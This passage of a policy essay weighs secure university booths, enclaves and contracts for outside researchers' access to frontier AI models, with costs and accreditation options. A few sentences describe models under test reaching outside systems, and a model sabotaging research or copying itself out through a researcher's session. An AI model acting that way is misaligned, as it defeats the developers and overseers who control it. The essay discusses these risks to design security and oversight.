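RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A developer that worries mainly about criminals could reasonably consider an upgraded booth, but one that expects an attack by a determined foreign intelligence agency couldn't rely on a library to protect direct access to the weights.

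### When the asset can act

The LEO dataset does nothing until Ruth runs a command, but a model with tools can write and run programs and open network connections. In 2026, models under test reached outside systems through misconfigured environments, a risk that datasets don't pose.

Amina's booth can't prevent this, because the model and its tools run on the developer's servers and the barriers around them have to be there too. The developer would also have to stop the model from using her session to reach the booth's computer and, from there, the university's network. Sending only pictures to the booth would help, although a flaw in the software that displays them could still let the model through. File transfers would be riskier, because Amina might open a program the model had written.

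Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a form of insider threat. They argue that most defences against spies also work against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it. For example, the limit on outgoing data works against both, because a terabyte takes the same time to pass through a narrow link whether a person or a model sends it.

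Amina could also bring in something harmful. Under the draft, all outside data would stay in a separate area until automated software had screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. The draft specifically mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But a safety researcher may need to test jailbreaks, so the screening could block her experiment. Screening would also give the developer a chance to read the test questions that Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to be able to keep private. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current detection methods aren't good enough to stop sophisticated attackers, so the screening could hinder Amina's work without making the developer much safer.

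### Another target on every campus

The main argument against booths is that each one gives attackers another way in. A network of 24 would add 24 doors, 24 campus connections and more than a hundred coordinators whom attackers could deceive or bribe. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that every extra point of contact is a weakness even if no one has found a bug in it.

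Physical tampering is a realistic risk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The SafePod's computer is in a locked cupboard, but its keyboard and mouse are on the desk. If a visitor could replace either cable with a malicious one, it might still be there when Amina arrived. A coordinator who meets a researcher only once every six weeks might not recognise the malicious cable.

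People may be easier to attack than equipment. On a scale from 1 to 5, RAND scored the feasibility of bribing someone at an average technology company as 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for the most capable states. A university library is unlikely to have prepared its staff any better for bribery attempts.

The developer would need one limit for the whole network and another for each booth. RAND suggests that, at level 4, the data sent over all connections in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. If 24 booths each sent 400 kilobytes an hour for 30 hours a week, they would send about 15 gigabytes a year. That is 1.5% of a terabyte, but RAND advises assuming that a thief might need only 100 gigabytes, and it is 15% of that.

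A booth's effect on overall risk depends on what it replaces. Some evaluators already reach unreleased models through an API from their own offices. If they moved to booths and the developer closed the old connections, attackers would face a few standard machines instead of many different laptops, and a stolen password would be much less useful. If the researchers would otherwise have worked on the developer's premises, or had no access at all, each booth would add a target.

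A SafePod therefore seems best suited to the kinds of access that developers already allow over the internet, and to a limited set of approved measurements of activations. Amina could do much of her experiment that way if the server strictly limited its output and never ran unapproved code on the weights. If she needed to run unapproved code, she should travel to the developer's safe room.

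## Who would accredit, host and pay for access points to frontier models

Amina could run much of her experiment from a SafePod if a developer agreed to connect the booth to its servers. Someone would still have to approve the booth, run it and pay for it. The SafePod Network has arranged all three for government data. Data services accept one standard, universities supply the staff, and a public funder pays.

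Frontier models have no equivalent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access, and described developers' decisions as ad hoc. The paper was written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts with Google's support.

The right-hand column below is an illustration of who might take each job, and nobody has announced such a plan.

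| Job | For SafePods | For frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard for the room | University of St Andrews | A government institute, an industry forum or an independent body |
| Approve people and projects | Data services and data owners | Developers, perhaps after a university review |
| Run the servers | Data services | Developers, or a public laboratory they trust |
| House the desk and check passports | Mostly universities | Universities |
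| Pay | Economic and Social Research Council, with hosts | A research funder, a charity or the developers |

### Choosing an accreditor

The accreditor would have to persuade rival companies to trust the same access point. The companies could write the standard themselves through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Hurel and colleagues name it as one place to work on secure access. The companies know best which secrets they want to protect, but they would be setting the terms on which outsiders examine them, and could make the standard so strict that hardly any university met it.

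Government AI institutes already have some of the trust needed to accredit access points. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The center has run more than 40 evaluations, and the newer agreements allow tests in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. Either body could probably judge whether a university room was secure enough to be an access point.

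Politics could still be an obstacle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. If Washington can delay the British government's own testers, British accreditation of a booth in Exeter may carry little weight. The American institute's remit has centred on national security since 2025, so it might not be interested in research on how a model treats depressed teenagers.

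Universities are better placed to vet researchers than to accredit access points. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities, or the US National AI Research Resource, review researchers before companies grant them access. This would spread the work of vetting and take part of the decision away from the company under study. The paper acknowledges that some companies may not want to share that decision.

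An independent non-profit could also accredit the access points. One candidate is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI developers. However, AVERI also tests models, so it might want to use the rooms it accredits. St Andrews avoids most of this conflict of interest because it doesn't own the data studied in its booths.

Splitting accreditation among several bodies seems most realistic. A government institute could inspect the rooms, universities could review the researchers, and developers could object to a room or a researcher on security grounds.

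### Proposals for shared facilities

The proposal closest to a SafePod is *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish. A SCIF is an American secure room for classified intelligence. The paper followed the leak of a Mistral model in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company that Mistral had given a copy. Meta's LLaMA had leaked earlier, a week after Meta announced it, while the company was gradually releasing it to researchers.

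Volkov and colleagues propose a secure reading room. Auditors would hand over their phones, pass armed guards and work on the model however they liked, but couldn't take paper or storage devices in or out. The paper's authors believe such rooms could "easily be cost-effective" in AI hubs and universities, though they leave the calculation to later work. They also suggest borrowing the secure rooms that some universities already have. A cheaper alternative, closer to the French SD-Box, is a laptop with no USB or printer connection that could only log in to the developer's research system.

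*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a pilot facility that protects the server instead of the researcher's room. An interface would release selected measurements of the model's internals but not the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much data could leave the system. The paper offers three ways to divide trust between the parties. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the measuring interface is still a design.

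Neither proposal describes a network of standard desks that several developers accept, but a university might not need to wait for one. Under Lightfoot's guide, a host can use its SafePoint to access another organisation's data for the host's own research, if the network approves the connection. Exeter could ask to connect a desk to an AI developer on that basis. Lightfoot was writing about research data, however, so St Andrews might well refuse.

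### Hosts and funders

Public laboratories already run AI models for outside researchers. Argonne, a US government laboratory, offers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and staff at several other national laboratories can log in with their own institutions' credentials (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Lawrence Livermore, another government laboratory, has helped to build a testbed where energy companies can upload models and attack them, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

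For a laboratory like these to hold a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights and give up control of the server. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), usually only evaluators with deep relationships with a developer, such as those working as its employees, get copies. The servers would therefore almost certainly stay with the developer at first.

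Who pays may also affect independence. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work, but it is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding, according to Tom's Guide. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has supported secure evaluation software for several years, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, would like secure evaluation to become public infrastructure.

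Developers could also pay into a common fund, which a research council would distribute. They can afford it, and no researcher would then rely on the company she was studying to pay for her access.

### Ten desks, worked through

Suppose ten universities each install one SafePoint SingleDesk for research on frontier models. The SafePod Network's 50% subsidy suggests a full price of £12,000 per desk before VAT. With 20% VAT, ten desks would cost £144,000, or about £29,000 a year if spread over five years. Delivery and changes to the rooms would be extra.

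The other fixed costs are assumptions. A central team of four, costing £90,000 per person including overheads, handles security, bookings and output checking. Vetting costs £1,000 a year for each of 40 researchers.

| Fixed cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ten desks | £29,000 |
| Central staff | £360,000 |
| Vetting | £40,000 |
| Secure connection, server upkeep and security tests | £200,000 |
| Total | £629,000 |

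The desks account for less than 5% of the total cost, so doubling their price would hardly change it, but two more members of staff would add £180,000.

Each session also uses computing time. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that ran an open model with about 744 billion weights on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Public prices for processors with the necessary encryption are scarce. VoltageGPU, which rents them out, advertises one for $864 a month at eight hours a day and says Microsoft's Azure charges $3,360. These figures come from marketing, so they are only a rough guide. Over a 30-day month they work out to $3.60 and $14 an hour, so a six-hour session on eight processors would cost between $173 and $672.

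The example includes £500 a session for computing, near the top of that range, and £50 for the coordinator's time. Researchers who shared one loaded model would pay less. If the developer insisted on reserving eight processors for the network all year, the yearly bill at the same prices would be about $250,000 to $980,000, regardless of how many people used them.

### How many people would come

METR has six evaluators embedded at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Five other evaluation projects at the two companies (by METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, and by SecureBio and Faculty at Anthropic) have no published team size. If each also had six people, the total would be 42, which gives a starting estimate of about 40 embedded evaluators.

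This is a guess at the number of people whom developers currently trust, and many of them wouldn't need a booth. Demand from everyone else is harder to estimate. *Model access for third-parties*, a blog post from mid-2026, lists 14 kinds of outside group that might want better access, from academic laboratories to grantmakers. But the post mainly argues for letting them use the best models to speed up their own work. An ordinary API would allow that, so the list exaggerates the demand for white-box research.

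The cost of a session depends heavily on how often the 40 people come:

| Use of the ten desks | Sessions a year | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher comes three times a year, as SafePod users did on average | 120 | £5,800 |
| Each desk is as busy as the average SafePod in 2023 | 610 | £1,600 |
| Each researcher comes weekly for 40 weeks | 1,600 | £940 |

Each session would cost £5,800, so it would probably be cheaper to fly Amina to San Francisco for a week, where the developer already has secure servers and staff to supervise her. Removing eight of the ten desks would save only about £190 a session, because the network would still have to pay the central team. A network with few users should therefore borrow staff from an organisation that already does this work. St Andrews has the booking system and trained coordinators, and a government institute has people who can vet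 researchers.

Interpretability researchers may visit more often than economists, since they tend to work by repeated small experiments. But a researcher who can leave a program running overnight doesn't need to sit in the booth. A pilot with two desks would show whether frequent visits or overnight runs were more common.

### Whether embedded evaluators are enough

Opponents of a network can argue that the few people who need deep access would be better off working inside the company. An embedded evaluator can read training records and ask an engineer why a test failed. Amina could do neither from a library, and she might misread activations that the person who trained the model could explain in five minutes. If only 40 people have both the skill and the developers' trust, building ten rooms for them seems hard to justify.

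However, the companies choose these evaluators and agree with them on what to study. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, although METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. Amina's question may not be in anyone's plans, and she has no way to add it. There are also few trusted people, partly because nobody outside these organisations can apply.

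An access point in Exeter would also spare Amina the move to California, which matters if she teaches on Thursdays or has children at school. It wouldn't help much if developers mostly served prestigious universities, as the American research data centres do. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how access programmes can include a wide range of institutions without entrenching inequalities.

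Supporters also like that evaluators would work away from the developer's premises, where company employees might watch them. In a university booth, a university employee would staff the door. But the developer would still run the server and could log every command Amina typed, so the booth would protect her from little more than being watched in person.

A single approval accepted by several developers is more promising for rooms than for people. If Amina wanted to try the same experiment on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all three could rely on one inspection of the booth, but they might not all accept her. The Indian Express reports discussions about preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, in case they carry secrets across. Amina would see far fewer secrets than an embedded evaluator, so the companies would have less reason to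 apply the rule to her.

### Whether remote access would be cheaper

Remote access would let a researcher work from her own office and would save the cost of the desk. A recent pilot suggests that it can also protect secrets on both sides. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. It works roughly like this:

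1. One side rents a machine with a secure enclave, a protected area whose chip encrypts everything in memory. Even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside. Both sides compare it with the software they agreed to run.
3. Google uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each side must approve the other's code before it runs. Either may black out secret passages, but those passages can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
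4. The enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

The protection fails if the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against a user. In this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the chipmakers wouldn't help Google read their questions. This still requires much less trust than an ordinary API does.

White-box work is also possible in an enclave, but it is slower. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded activations in the 744-billion-weight test, and encryption made this take 33% to 38% longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for the company that supplied the enclave platform, attribute most of the delay to the recording software, which makes the processors exchange many more encrypted messages. They think better software could reduce the delay.

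The objection about remote access is a good one, but the saving is modest, because someone working from home would still need vetting, a secure server, output checking and computing time. In the ten-desk example, with 610 sessions a year, going fully remote would remove the desks and the coordinators' time. That would save about £100 of the £1,600 cost per session, plus the cost of any security testing that concerned the desks.

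For that £100, the developer gets a passport check and a clean computer in a known place. Whether this is worth the money depends on the experiment. A fixed test that returns one score hardly needs a booth, because the evaluator sees so little. If Amina spends weeks looking through the activations of an unreleased model, the developer has more reason to check who is at the keyboard. An enclave and a booth protect different things, so a cautious developer could use both.

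### Whether open models remove the need

Anyone can already study large open models without permission, including the one in Pour Demain's test. Researchers can share their methods and repeat one another's experiments on these models, which is hard with a model that only 40 approved people can reach. A funder with £629,000 a year might produce more good research by paying for computing time on open models.

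This is probably right for developing methods, and Amina would need fewer booth sessions if she tested her program on an open model first. But she would still need the closed model to answer her original question, because an open model can't reveal a fault that appears only in a newer closed one. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the companies.

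### The developer's veto

All of this depends on a developer agreeing. The departments that own LEO can also refuse Ruth, but as public bodies they have some duty to support research in the public interest. A company has no such duty to Amina. It could turn her down because she criticised its last model, or cut her off halfway through if her early results looked embarrassing.

Relying on goodwill can also make researchers cautious. In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, one participant argued that evaluators should keep quiet about any special access they have, so that other groups don't pester the companies for the same. Another was baffled that safety researchers were making the companies' arguments for them.

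A contract between the network and each developer could limit the veto. The following terms are an illustration, though several draw on existing proposals:

- The developer can refuse an accredited researcher only for listed reasons, such as a past security breach or work for a competitor, and must give the reason in writing.
- Approval lasts until the end of the project. The developer can suspend access at once if it suspects a breach, but an independent panel then reviews the suspension. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a similar appeal for researchers whose accounts a company suspends.
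- The researcher can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that she may dispute in public, as METR can at Anthropic.
- The network publishes how many applications each developer refuses.

Hurel and colleagues add terms that would reassure the developer, including expiry dates for access, prompt notice of any breach and a security assessment before work begins. They also suggest legal protection for good-faith research.

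Such a contract would stop a developer from quietly dropping a critic, but no developer has to sign it, and one that did could decline to renew. A funder could make refusal less likely by recruiting two or three companies at once, so that a refusal by one would stand out.

Only a law could require developers to give researchers access to their models. The EU code is voluntary and gives no individual researcher a right of access to a particular model. The White House accord of September 2026, in which leading developers promised to use external auditors, is also voluntary.

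A stronger law would have a public body decide which researchers and projects qualify, and would require the largest developers to give them access to models from accredited sites. It would also have to define the minimum level of access, such as the right to record activations, because a developer could otherwise comply by offering only a chat window. Developers could still object on security grounds, but a regulator or court would decide whether the objection was genuine.

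Britain could make this a condition of selling a model in the country. But the best-known companies affected would be American, and the White House has already objected to British officials testing those companies' new models first.
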